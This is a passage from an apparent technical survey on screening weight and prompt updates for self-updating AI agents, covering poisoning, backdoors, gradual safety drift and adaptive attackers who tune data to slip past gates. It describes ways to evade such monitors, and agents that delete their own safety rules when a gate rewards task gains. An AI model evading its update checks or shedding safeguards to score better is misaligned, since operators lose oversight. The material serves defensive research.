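Replacing the curvature $C$ with the Fisher matrix turns this into the score test for one example, up to a constant. Researchers often use it to find wrong labels, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* describes high scores as typical of both mislabelled examples and outliers.

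Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, used the score to find correctly labelled examples that a biased model needs more of, such as a seagull in a desert when nearly all the other seagulls are by the sea. The plain score's precision was mostly below 25%. It worked better on a model from early in training that they had deliberately made more biased. They then trained more on the high-scoring examples, whereas someone looking for wrong labels would have removed them.

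Measuring an example's influence on other examples can also confuse poison with legitimate news. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), 20% of the chest X-rays were deliberately mislabeled. The training scans with the most harmful influence on a misclassified scan included more wrong labels than expected by chance, but also scans with odd patterns or artefacts.

An unusual example can be legitimate and still do harm. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) used self-influence to find outliers in benign data, and fine-tuning on them badly weakened a model's safety. A high self-influence score is therefore a good reason to test an example's effects, even when nobody suspects an attack.

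Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no detector can separate planted patterns from natural ones without an assumption about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in an image dataset and kept the correct labels. The trained classifier then tended to label other pictures as cats when they contained a hat. Cats in hats are plausible training data, so no single picture was obviously wrong.

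Their own detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one for which an extra example changes the model's predictions most. But they also mention that adding a picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed. A live agent's first examples of a real new topic could be just as influential.

### Honest participants who resemble attackers

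Federated learning provides the closest large body of evidence. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that hospitals with different patients, for example, can send gradients that legitimately point in different directions. *ProDiGy* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) reports that very uneven data can resemble an attack even when there are no attackers. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) found that existing defences against malicious participants failed to train a good model on uneven data, even with no malicious participants present.

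*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often defences reject honest updates. In its setting, participants whose data the model fits badly send larger updates so that the model improves for them too. A defence that filtered by size rejected 22% to 36% of the updates from the fifth of honest participants with the highest loss, and caught only 61% to 69% of malicious updates.

Their alternative, FUSE, uses 20 trusted examples of each class, such as each type of object in a set of pictures. The server computes a gradient for every class and tries to reproduce each participant's update as a mixture of these gradients, with no negative amounts. An honest update should still fit if the participant's data has an unusual share of cats and dogs, but many malicious updates don't. FUSE rejects updates that are implausibly large or fit badly. Across four datasets, it rejected 0% to 10% of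 the high-loss honest updates and caught 86% to 99.8% of the malicious ones, except in one attack on a classifier of news articles, where it caught none.

FUSE works because it checks updates against a specific description of honest ones, rather than testing whether they are unusual in general. The description assumes the server already knows every class, so an update from a participant with the first honest examples of a new class might fit no mixture and be rejected. An agent learning about a newly released software library could have the same problem.

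## Harm that builds up over many accepted updates

Suppose a gate allows each update a KL divergence of up to 0.002 nats from the previous version. At first, the folder agent deletes immediately on 10% of requests. One update raises this to 12%, a divergence of 0.00199 nats, so the gate accepts it. The next raises it to 14%, a divergence of 0.00173 nats, and is also accepted. After ten accepted updates of this size, which take about two days at one every five hours, the agent deletes immediately on 30% of requests. Its divergence from the original version is now 0.116 nats, 58 times the limit for a single update.

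A reward that slightly favors the wrong behavior in every cycle is enough to cause this harm, even without an attacker. Composer drifted this way when it developed a habit of asking questions instead of editing.

Adding up the gate's readings doesn't solve the problem, because the ten divergences total only 0.0133 nats, about a ninth of the true divergence. KL divergence grows with the square of a small movement, so ten equal steps produce about a hundred times the divergence of one step if they all point in the same direction, but only about ten times if their directions are unrelated.

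A theorem in *MMLA* (2026) gives a safe way to add the steps. If update $i$ has a divergence of $\kappa_i$, the probability of any behaviour can change over the whole sequence by at most

$$\sum_i \sqrt{\kappa_i / 2}.$$

For the folder agent this gives 0.26, and the true change is 0.20. But if every update uses its full 0.002 nats, the sum passes 1 after 32 updates, which takes less than a week, and from then on it no longer limits how large the change could be.

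### Refusals after several rounds of harmless training

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal and coding data, one after another. With ordinary LoRA training, a score combining refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on coding, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders. In every order, both models ended up complying with more harmful requests than before, and much of the variation appeared after the last task.

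Neither experiment had a gate to accept or reject updates, and each sequence contained only three large updates. The experiments show that harmless training can erode safety, but not how often small, accepted updates do so. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that existing evidence doesn't establish how common drift is without an attacker. A proper test would need a harmless stream of data, a fixed set of safety questions, and a record of which updates the system accepted and rejected.

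### How training can curve towards sensitive weights

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proposes a mechanism by which harmless training could damage refusals even though its gradient at first has nothing to do with them. It requires three conditions:

- **A sensitive subspace.** The Fisher information for a safety skill, such as refusing harmful requests, is concentrated in a few directions of the weights.
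- **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient of the new task starts out almost perpendicular to those directions, so the first-order rule predicts almost no harm.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the new task's gradient turns towards the sensitive directions.

Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero. Refusals depend only on $a$, and the loss on the new task is $-b + 0.2ab$. The gradient at the start is $(0, -1)$, so the first step moves only $b$. As $b$ grows, the gradient for $a$ becomes $0.2b$, and training moves $a$ too. After training time $t$ (the number of steps multiplied by the step size), $b$ is about $t$ and $a$ is about $-0.1t^2$. If the Fisher information for $a$ is 1, the safety loss is $\tfrac12 a^2$, or $0.005t^4$. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the safety loss by 16, from 0.005 at $t = 1$ to 0.08 at $t = 2$.

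For a large model with new-task gradient $g$, the movement early in training is

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\,(\nabla g)\,g.$$

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, but the second has one that grows with $t^2$. Since the safety loss grows with the square of that component, by the theorem it grows at least in proportion to $\gamma^2 t^4$, where $\gamma$ measures the strength of the coupling. If the first gradient already has a substantial component in the subspace, the loss grows with $t^2$, which is faster at the start.

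### Assumptions and objections

The main theorem assumes that the starting model is optimal for every safety skill, as does the same work's result on KL divergence. No deployed model meets this assumption. An appendix replaces it with a weaker condition, that the safety loss near the starting weights is at least the Fisher quadratic form minus a third-order error.

That error leaves a gap in the proof. The total movement is proportional to $t$, so the error can be proportional to $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. At $t = 0.1$, $t^3$ is 0.001 and $t^4$ is 0.0001, so subtracting the error can cancel the bound. The two-weight example does not have this problem because $b$ has no effect on refusals, and the general proof would need a similar assumption. If the sensitive subspace rotates during training, the coupling must also be strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

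The theorem describes continuous training on one fixed loss. A self-updating agent gets new data every cycle, so harm may not grow with the fourth power of the number of accepted updates.

The experiments measured neither $\gamma$ nor growth over time. One part estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers and found it concentrated in a few directions. Another fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had a language model rate their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives some of the average ratings:

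| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* concludes that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but two of the LoRA results for Llama contradict this.

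Each finished update was also given an "overlap score", the Fisher quadratic form on a compressed version of the weights. When training changed all the weights, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. But the maths problems counted as harmless, with low overlap, and still made Qwen nearly as harmful as the bad medical advice did. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness, so a gate for adapters couldn't rely on it.

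Other work disputes that there is a separate sensitive subspace. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that helpful and harmful updates mostly use the same directions, so blocking those directions also suppresses general learning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on an account in which safety holds steady within a region of weight space and collapses abruptly at its edge. If that account is right, there would be no gradual decline in safety for a gate to detect before the collapse.

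### The late-layer account

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested the common explanation that refusals fail because some harmless examples have gradients that conflict with refusal. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training until it complied with none of their harmful test requests, then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions. After the fine-tuning, a version trained on 256 extra safety examples complied with 85.7% of the requests, and a version trained on about 10,000 complied with 59.6%.

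They then chose the 100 instructions with the least gradient conflict. These still led the two models to comply with 54% to 55% of harmful requests under one way of ranking conflict and 62% to 71% under another. Random sets gave 83% and 63%. Conflicting examples are therefore sufficient to break refusals but not necessary, so a gate that filtered them all out could still approve a harmful update.

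Guo, Chen and colleagues locate the change in the last layers. For each layer, they measured the largest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher matrix, which shows how sharply refusals depend on the weights there. After training on the 100 instructions, this value fell in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in part of the last one, compared with 1.2-fold for a model trained on science questions. They conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. Forcing every answer to begin with a phrase like "I'm sorry" cut compliance in the more heavily trained model from 59.6% to 2.1%, which supports this conclusion.

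The layer measurements are less convincing. The empirical Fisher grows when a model stops fitting the recorded refusals, so part of the rise may reflect only that the model no longer refuses, though this wouldn't explain why the Fisher fell in the middle layers. Copying the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But the model computes its output from that state in one short step, so copying it should work almost wherever the damage arose.

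LoRA slowed the damage but did not stop it. In the more heavily trained model, compliance rose from 11% after 100 instructions to 31% after 5,000, so a gate that tested the adapter after only the first 100 instructions would underestimate the eventual harm.

### Harm that appears only in combination

Some updates have almost no effect alone but a large effect together. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied agents that edit their own written instructions while their weights stay frozen. Four overlapping rules stopped the agent from using another person's login details, and two of them were each sufficient alone. In each round, the proposed update deleted one rule, and the simplest gate accepted the update if the agent then solved more tasks.

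In five of six runs with this gate, the agent ended up unprotected. Across three kinds of gate, 32 accepted deletions left the agent protected. The batches used for those decisions included 114 tasks designed to expose misuse, and none revealed new harm.

A strict significance test prevented most accidental deletions of the rule, but not those that really improved performance because following the rule took effort. More test data made this worse. In one setting, all six agents kept their protection with batches of 20 tasks but lost it with batches of 40, which were large enough for the test to detect the small gain from deleting the rule.

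Weights could have the same weakness. Suppose two groups of weights each independently prevent 99.9% of dangerous deletions, so one in a million gets through. An update that disables the first group raises this to one in a thousand, which a test on 500 reference prompts would probably miss. The first group's Fisher information is also close to zero, because the second group still prevents nearly every dangerous deletion. If another update then disables the second group, every dangerous deletion goes through.

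Before accepting an edit, So and colleagues tried removing each remaining rule in turn to check that the agent would still be safe. This kept every agent protected, but in one setting it lowered the share of tasks solved by 35 percentage points. Weights have no labelled rules, so a gate could disable parts of the network instead, but the experiments don't show whether that would work.

Accumulated harm can appear suddenly in the final update. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021), Pang, Yang and colleagues reported that one update cut an image classifier's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 benchmark from 82.09% to 27.66%, after a preparatory phase in which accuracy looked normal. Clarke and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that data can also interact within one training set, where poisoned examples with little or no effect alone can create a backdoor when combined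 with clean, contrasting examples.

### Measuring from the anchor model

The simplest remedy for gradual drift is to compare every update with the same fixed version of the agent. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) analyses this for agents that rewrite their prompts. Suppose a gate lets the score in any task category fall by up to 5 percentage points. If it compares each version with the previous one, ten accepted edits can lower a category's score by 50 points. If it compares each version with the starting one, the total loss stays within 5 points plus measurement error, however many edits it accepts.

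In simulations where gains in one category often hurt another, the gate that compared each update with the previous version lost more than 20 points in some category in 20% to 58% of runs. With the fixed anchor, this happened in fewer than 1% of runs. In experiments with a real language model, 13 of 30 runs without any category check had such a loss. In one, the average score rose from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. None of the runs with a fixed anchor had such a loss, but they gained 37 points on average, compared with 44 for a gate that accepted any apparent improvement. These runs accepted too few edits to test slow accumulation.

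Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained a model to keep matching the original's logits on 500 stored prompts as its weights were updated. Mistral's compliance with harmful requests ended 5.4 points below the original on average, and its needless refusals rose by 5.1 points. Training directly on refusals cut compliance by 51.1 points but raised needless refusals by 53.4. Matching the original changes the model's behavior less, but it also preserves the original's faults.

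### What a cumulative budget costs

A limit on the distance from the anchor is a cumulative budget, and a learner that keeps learning will use it up. The table assumes a total budget of 0.1 nats and the quadratic approximation:

| | Updates in one direction | Updates in unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| Updates of 0.002 nats before the budget runs out | 7 | 50 |
| Time in a five-hour loop | 1.5 days | 10 days |
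| Limit per update if the budget must last a year | 0.00000003 nats | 0.00006 nats |

For the budget to last a year, each update would have to be about 250 times smaller in the first case and 6 times smaller in the second. Updates that teach the model true news also use up the budget. Correcting the model's answer about who directs the agency used about 2.7 nats on that question, so 18 such corrections in a reference set of 500 questions would use nearly all of the budget.

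An operator can restart the budget by evaluating the current version thoroughly and making it the new anchor. But drift can still build up from one anchor to the next, so keeping two budgets is safer. The first covers behaviour that should never change, such as asking before a dangerous deletion, and is always measured from the original anchor. The second covers facts and skills and restarts after each full evaluation.

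Wu and colleagues show that with a fixed total budget for statistical error and a limit on the evidence in each test, the expected number of accepted updates is finite.

Suppose no test result can be more than 1,000 times as likely for a good update as for a useless one. The chance of accepting a good update is then at most 1,000 times the error allowance for that decision. If the allowances add up to 10%, the gate will accept at most 100 updates on average over its lifetime, about three weeks' worth at Composer's top speed. Collecting more evidence for later decisions can avoid this limit. Restarting the error budget also lets learning continue, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each edit a shrinking share of the error budget and accepts the risk that its gate will eventually refuse every change indefinitely.

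### Recomputing the sensitive subspace

A gate could instead remove the part of each update that lies in the sensitive subspace. In the two-weight example, removing every change to $a$ keeps refusals intact while training continues to update $b$. In a real network, the subspace changes as the weights change, so the gate has to recompute it.

After each subject area, SafeAnchor estimates the safety subspace from 500 safety examples and merges it with the earlier one. It removes most of the new gradient's component in the merged subspace. It also tests refusals on 200 separate prompts and retrains the model briefly if the refusal rate falls more than 5% below the original. After medical, legal and coding training, the safety score was 85.2, compared with 43.6 for ordinary training and 67.4 for SafeGrad. The score on the three subjects was only 1.3 points lower than with ordinary training.

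Finding the subspace took about 12 minutes per subject on two processors, which would fit into a five-hour cycle. The brief retraining ran only 3 times in 15 subject changes, so it probably explains little of the improvement. SafeAnchor also penalises KL divergence during training, but it measures divergence from the previous model, so this penalty alone would allow gradual drift.

It also matters whether the sensitive component is removed before or after the optimizer step, because the optimizer can reintroduce it. Suppose the sensitive direction is $(1, 1)$ and the cleaned gradient is $(2, -2)$, which has no component in that direction. If Adam then divides the entries by 1 and 4, the update becomes $(2, -0.5)$, which does. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) compared removal at different stages on a 500-million-parameter model and found that only removing the component from the finished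 update kept it out completely. A gate can do this because it receives the finished update.

### Full evaluation and rollback

Periodic evaluation can find harm that every small test missed, but it can also miss harm that appears and is repaired between evaluations. In all 13 of Hamm and Zhang's runs that lost a category, later edits had repaired the loss by the end. An evaluation of the final version would have missed it, but users would have had the worse version in the meantime. Safety questions therefore belong in the test suite for every version that goes live, with longer evaluations at intervals.

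Measurements inside the model are a poor substitute for safety tests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked an internal direction that researchers have linked to refusals. Training on refusals made the models safer than training them to match the original model's logits did, even though it turned this direction further from its starting point.

When an evaluation finds harm, the operator can go back to the last good version. Storing every version for a year takes about 30 GB for the 8.4-million-weight adapter in the earlier cost example, and about 25 TB for all 7 billion weights. If full evaluations run weekly, a rollback can discard up to a week of useful learning.

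Undoing only the latest update may not be enough. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the version just before the collapse looked normal but was already vulnerable. When the drift is gradual, a search through the saved versions can find the first one that fails a test, but the update that produced it may be no worse than the ones before it. Deleting that update's training data would then leave most of the cause in place.

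Repair can preserve more of what the agent has learned. In the late-layer study, 10 safety examples fully restored refusals after training on 100 ordinary instructions, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. But the operator has to know which behaviour to repair, and must still correct the data or reward that caused the drift.

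## Testing the gate against an attacker who knows it

Gradual drift can happen without an attacker, but some users may deliberately choose the data they supply to get harmful updates past the gate. Such an *adaptive adversary* needs only one kind of harmful update that reliably passes, even if the gate rejects most others.

### What an attacker may know and control

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The more attackers know about a gate, the fewer attempts they waste:

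| The attacker knows | What this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the gate | Submitting ordinary poison and hoping that it passes |
| The method | Avoiding the kinds of example that the method is meant to catch |
| The method and the threshold | Aiming just below the cut-off, using an estimate of the score |
| The weights as well | Computing each score in advance and submitting only what passes |

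Knowing the reference set also helps, because it shows which behaviour the gate doesn't measure.

Operators can't count on secrecy. Anyone can compute the scores if the weights are public. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that attackers may still infer a good deal from the model's answers when the weights are private. A self-updating product also reveals the gate's decisions, since attackers can try the next version and see whether their data had any effect.

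Controlling a few training examples can be enough for an attacker. Reddy and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 examples with no harmful content. Attacks on the model succeeded 13% of the time when the examples were random, and over 70% of the time when He and colleagues had picked them by their gradients. A gate that computes the same gradients could find such examples, but a filter that reads only the text probably couldn't.

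Attackers may also control when their examples arrive. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. One knows the whole data stream and can insert examples anywhere, while the other sees only past data and can insert examples only at fixed positions. Attackers can also exploit user feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel and colleagues, 2025), cited by Metales and Grabenheinrich, found that one ordinary user could plant lasting false facts through prompts and up or down votes.

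### The trouble with fixed attacks

Averaging a gate's results over several fixed attacks understates what an attacker who can choose between them would achieve. 

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on altered pictures that fool image classifiers, recommends scoring each picture by whichever attack works best on it. Three attacks that each succeed on 30% of pictures look moderately weak on their own, but if no two succeed on the same picture, an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on 90%.

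The same work defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises many academic tests for omitting such attacks. That paper is about malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads, but its criticism applies at least as much to a gate on weight updates, because attackers can adjust their data and try again every cycle.

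An adaptive test can be too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) argues that an attack designed around a defence should almost always do much better than one that ignores it. If both do equally well, the adaptive attack is most likely badly designed.

### The most harm that fits inside a Fisher budget

A distance test limits the size of an update but leaves the attacker free to choose its direction. The gate's designer can calculate the worst case. Let $h$ be the gradient of some harm, such as the log-odds of deleting files immediately, so that a small update $d$ raises the harm by $h^\top d$. With a budget of $e$ nats, the worst update that the gate accepts solves

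$$\max_d \; h^\top d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top F d \le e.$$

At the maximum, the update uses the whole budget, and no small change that stays within the budget can increase the harm. This happens only when $h$ is parallel to $Fd$, the gradient of the budget term, so $d = cF^{-1}h$ for some number $c$. Putting this into the budget gives $c = \sqrt{2e / (h^\top F^{-1} h)}$, and the harm is

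$$h^\top d = \sqrt{2e \; h^\top F^{-1} h}.$$

In the earlier two-weight model, $F = \text{diag}(100, 0.01)$. With a budget of 0.002 nats, the limit is $\sqrt{0.004 \times 0.01}$, or about 0.006, if the harm depends only on the first weight, so that $h = (1, 0)$. If it depends only on the second, the limit is $\sqrt{0.004 \times 100}$, or about 0.63. For an agent that deletes immediately on 10% of requests, that rate could rise to 10.06% under the first limit and 17% under the second.

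Tightening the budget reduces the harm only slowly, because the harm scales with the square root of the budget. The gate would need a budget 10,000 times smaller to limit harm along the second direction to 0.006 as well, and that would block nearly all useful learning through the first weight.

The second direction is dangerous because tests on the reference set barely detect it. An update can change behaviour that is missing from the set with almost no effect on the measured distance. Suppose only one of the 500 reference prompts asks the agent to clear out a folder shared with another team. If the other 499 answers stay the same, an average of 0.002 nats allows a change of 1 nat on that prompt, enough to raise the deletion probability there from 10% to 76%. With 50 such prompts, the limit would be about 17%, and with none there would be no limit. These figures use the actual KL divergence,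 so a more accurate distance test wouldn't help.

*PoisonForge* (2026) supports this lesson with real language models. Planted training data taught them to mention a chosen name in their answers to one kind of task. On three standard benchmarks, the accuracy of the 12 poisoned models differed from that of the originals by an average of 1.0 percentage point and at most 3.4. A gate that checked only those scores would probably have accepted them.

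Besides adding prompts, a gate can limit movement in directions it can't measure. If it adds 1 to each diagonal entry of $F$, the worst harm along the second axis falls from 0.63 to 0.063, while the limit along the first hardly changes. But useful changes along the second axis also shrink by a factor of ten.

The bound covers the worst update the gate permits, but an attacker may not be able to find training data that produce it. The bound also assumes that harm grows linearly with the update. It covers only a single update, so total harm can grow over repeated updates unless the gate measures from a fixed anchor.

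### GradSentry's attacker

Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry, which flags examples whose gradients spread over many directions, against an attacker who knew how it scores examples, how it sets its threshold and which layer it examines. The attacker mixed more ordinary content into the poisoned examples but kept the same trigger and planted output. The table covers two strengths of this attack on each dataset, and separate runs on data with no poison.

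| Dataset | Backdoor success without a filter, % | Poisoned examples caught, % | Flagged examples that were clean, % | Clean examples flagged when there was no poison, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 66–98 | 100 | 43–44 | 10.6 |
| FreebaseQA | about 100 | 100 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.06 |
| CoQA | 99–100 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| NQ | 99 | 100 | 4–5 | 0.6 |

The fourth column is calculated from the F1 score. When recall (the share of poison caught) is 100%, precision (the share of flagged examples that are poison) is F1/(2 − F1). The best F1 score on WebQA was 72.6%, which gives a precision of 57%, so more than four in ten flagged examples were clean.

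The filter flagged about 8% of the clean examples. At that rate, nearly nine in ten flagged examples would be clean if poison made up 1% of the data instead of the 10% in this test.

Recall was perfect against an informed attacker, but the attack was probably weak. On WebQA, F1 was 69.7–73.4% in the ordinary tests and 72.0–72.6% in the adaptive ones, and the other datasets also showed almost no difference. By the check described above, this similarity is a warning sign. The attacker kept the long link text that every attack in the study adds to its answers. If entropy partly measures answer length, as seems likely, the attacker left the most important feature unchanged.

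Zhao and colleagues argue that any change that keeps the backdoor working must also keep its gradient signature, but eight runs of one attack can't establish this. Elsewhere they call their evaluation incomplete and leave attackers who directly minimise the entropy score to future work. They expect such attacks to be much harder, since text can only be changed in whole tokens and weakening a gradient doesn't by itself lower its entropy.

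### Lies chosen to pass the check

In their October 2026 study of true and false claims, Metales and Grabenheinrich considered an attacker who can run the original model and submits only lies that would pass the prior-conflict check. About 23% of the lies about known facts would pass it. With phi4 as the judge, 11.5% of these screened lies passed both the check and the judge, compared with 2.6% of unscreened lies. With Llama 3.2 as the judge, the figures were 5.2% and 1.2%. Screened lies passed about 4.4 times as often with either judge.

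That factor is almost exactly 1 divided by 0.23, because screening only removes lies that would have failed. An attacker with 1,000 ready-made lies gets about 26 past phi4 and the check with or without screening. With screening, the attacker submits only 230 of them, so the operator has far fewer rejections to notice. If only submissions are limited and the attacker can write as many lies as needed, screening raises the number that get through in 1,000 submissions from 26 to 115.

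The percentages are based on very few cases, 11 accepted lies for phi4 and 5 for Llama. Metales and Grabenheinrich calculated them from saved verdicts and did not train a model on the screened lies. The attacker also chose from a fixed list and did not try to fool the judge, so a determined attacker could probably do better. The result is good evidence that the prior-conflict check fails against an attacker who has the model, but it provides no evidence that the judge would resist an attacker who tried to fool it.

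### When no defence is guaranteed to recover

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study when a learner can recover from poisoned data. Their learner trains on tasks in sequence, with a penalty for moving away from its previous weights, as in elastic weight consolidation. The attacker knows the current model and data and tries to worsen the model's overall performance. They count a defence as successful if the learner's error shrinks to zero as the number of tasks grows.

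| Tasks poisoned | Size of each attack | Effect on the data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Bounded | Shifts the average | None |
| A fixed share | Unbounded | Shift or noise | None |
| A fixed number | Unbounded | Shift or noise | Error shrinks to zero |
| A fixed share | Bounded | Noise only | Error shrinks to zero |

(An attack counts as unbounded if its size can grow at least as fast as the number of tasks.)

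A learner that estimates a number by averaging shows why these cases differ. Suppose the true value is 0, but an attacker makes one task in ten report 1. The average settles at 0.1 and stays there. If the attacker stops after poisoning ten tasks, the error after 1,000 tasks is 0.01 and keeps shrinking. If the poisoned tasks instead report +1 or −1 at random, they mostly cancel, so the typical error after 1,000 tasks is again about 0.01.

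An attacker's steady shift can look exactly like a real change in the world, so a penalty strong enough to block the shift would also block legitimate updates. The claim study could not separate lies from legitimate updates for the same reason.

Hu and Duan prove that in some cases no defence of this kind is guaranteed to recover, but they do not prove that every attack succeeds. Their theorem covers only defences that regulate how far the weights move. A gate that checks claims against outside sources uses information that this learner lacks.

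For rare attacks, one proposed test examines pairs of updates. A single large update is ambiguous because it may come from a clean task correcting damage from earlier poisoning. The test therefore combines the two latest updates into a score that cancels the effect of everything before them. If the score is unusually high, the system discards both updates, since the score doesn't show which one was poisoned. With $K$ poisoned tasks out of $T$, the error from the attack is at most proportional to $K^2/T$, so if $K$ doubles, $T$ must quadruple to keep the same bound.

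In an experiment with 100 image-recognition tasks, Hu and Duan poisoned ten at random. The score peaked at every attack, while accuracy looked nearly normal. That is encouraging, but an attacker who knew the score wouldn't choose tasks at random. The proof also assumes a linear model, poisoned labels only, and the same true weights for every task. Because the stream contains no legitimate new information, the proof can't show whether the test would discard a true correction.

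When small noise affects many tasks, most of the damage can come from the direction that the data constrain least. With the standard penalty, the squared error that the attack adds along a direction is inversely proportional to how strongly the data constrain that direction. If two directions have strengths of 100 and 0.01, the attack adds 10,000 times more error along the second. The harm bound showed the same weakness in a different setting. Hu and Duan's alternative penalty spreads the error over several directions so that no single weak one dominates.

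No method did best against both kinds of attack. A learner that replayed stored clean examples resisted rare shifts better than elastic weight consolidation alone, but did significantly worse than the penalty methods under frequent noise.

### Poison without a spectral trace

GradSentry looks for poison in a *spectrum*, the list of strengths of a matrix's main directions. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies a different spectrum, which describes how sharply the model's loss reacts to small changes in the input. In a simplified model of very wide networks, a cluster of poisoned examples that changes a prediction by $\Delta f$ adds a spike to this spectrum of size

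$$\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,(\Delta f)^2.$$

Here $r$ is the distance between the input that triggers the backdoor and the poisoned training examples, and $\ell$ is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar.

With $\ell = 1$, a poison cluster that would change the prediction by 1 if $r$ were zero changes it by 0.88 at $r = 0.5$ and adds a spike of 0.19. At $r = 0.1$, it changes the prediction by 0.995 but adds a spike of only 0.01. Reducing $r$ from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore makes the attack slightly stronger and its spike about twenty times smaller. If clean data already produce spikes of 0.05, only the attack at $r = 0.5$ is detectable. Linear models don't have this blind spot, because their ratio of spike to squared effect doesn't vanish.

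Granziol also tested deep image classifiers. As the share of poisoned images rose, the backdoor became effective before the trigger showed up clearly in the spectrum. Penalising the model's sensitivity to its inputs weakened the attacks but always lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images helped only when combined with the penalty.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to GradSentry or the Fisher matrix, which both concern changes in weights. But it does show that a backdoor can be effective without leaving a visible mark in a spectrum. Anyone who relies on a spectral test therefore needs evidence that it catches attackers who try to hide from the particular spectrum it uses.

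### Limits that hold against every attacker

An error that never disappears may still be small. Bose and colleagues calculate a *certificate*, an upper limit on the long-run average harm that any attacker can do. They assume that each new data point comes from the attacker with fixed probability $\epsilon$. The attacker sees the learner's full history and can submit anything from an allowed set, such as the points that a filter accepts.

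The proof assigns a number $\lambda(\theta)$ to every possible setting of the weights. Suppose that, for all weights $\theta$ and all allowed submissions,

$$\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta_{\text{next}})] - \lambda(\theta) \le c,$$

where $\ell$ is the current harm. Summing over many steps cancels every $\lambda$ except the first and the last. If $\lambda$ stays within fixed limits, their difference becomes negligible when divided by the number of steps. The average harm is therefore at most $c$.

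The averaging learner moves its estimate $\theta$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new value $z$. The true average is 0, the attacker can submit at most 1, and the harm is $\theta$. With $\lambda(\theta) = \theta/\eta$, the expected change in $\lambda$ is $-\theta + \epsilon z$, and adding the harm leaves $\epsilon z$, which is at most $\epsilon$. If the attacker supplies 10% of the data, the average error can't exceed 0.1, however closely the attacker watches the learner. A filter that limits submissions to 0.5 would halve this bound.

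Bose and colleagues computed certificates for linear image classifiers with 1% to 5% poisoned data. Three kinds of attack did less harm than the certified maximum, as expected of a valid certificate. The true worst case lies between the strongest attack tested and that maximum. The researchers also tested a linear model that scores answers for helpfulness, a small version of the reward models used to train chatbots. Some combinations of learning rate and penalty made the learner far more vulnerable than others, so certificates can help engineers choose settings before an attack.

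The method is far from ready to use as a gate for a language model. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work, and the calculation requires knowing what clean data look like, which a live system can only estimate. An average can also hide the most serious harm. A backdoor that triggers once a year and deletes a company's files may barely change the average over all requests.

### Four online filters in 2019

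Wang and colleagues ran an early test of filters for a live data stream against an attacker who knew exactly what each one accepted. The learner was a logistic regression that updated after every example. One filter limited an example's length, another limited its distance from the average of its class, and the third was the slab defence described earlier. In the fourth defence, the attacker supplied examples but someone else labelled them.

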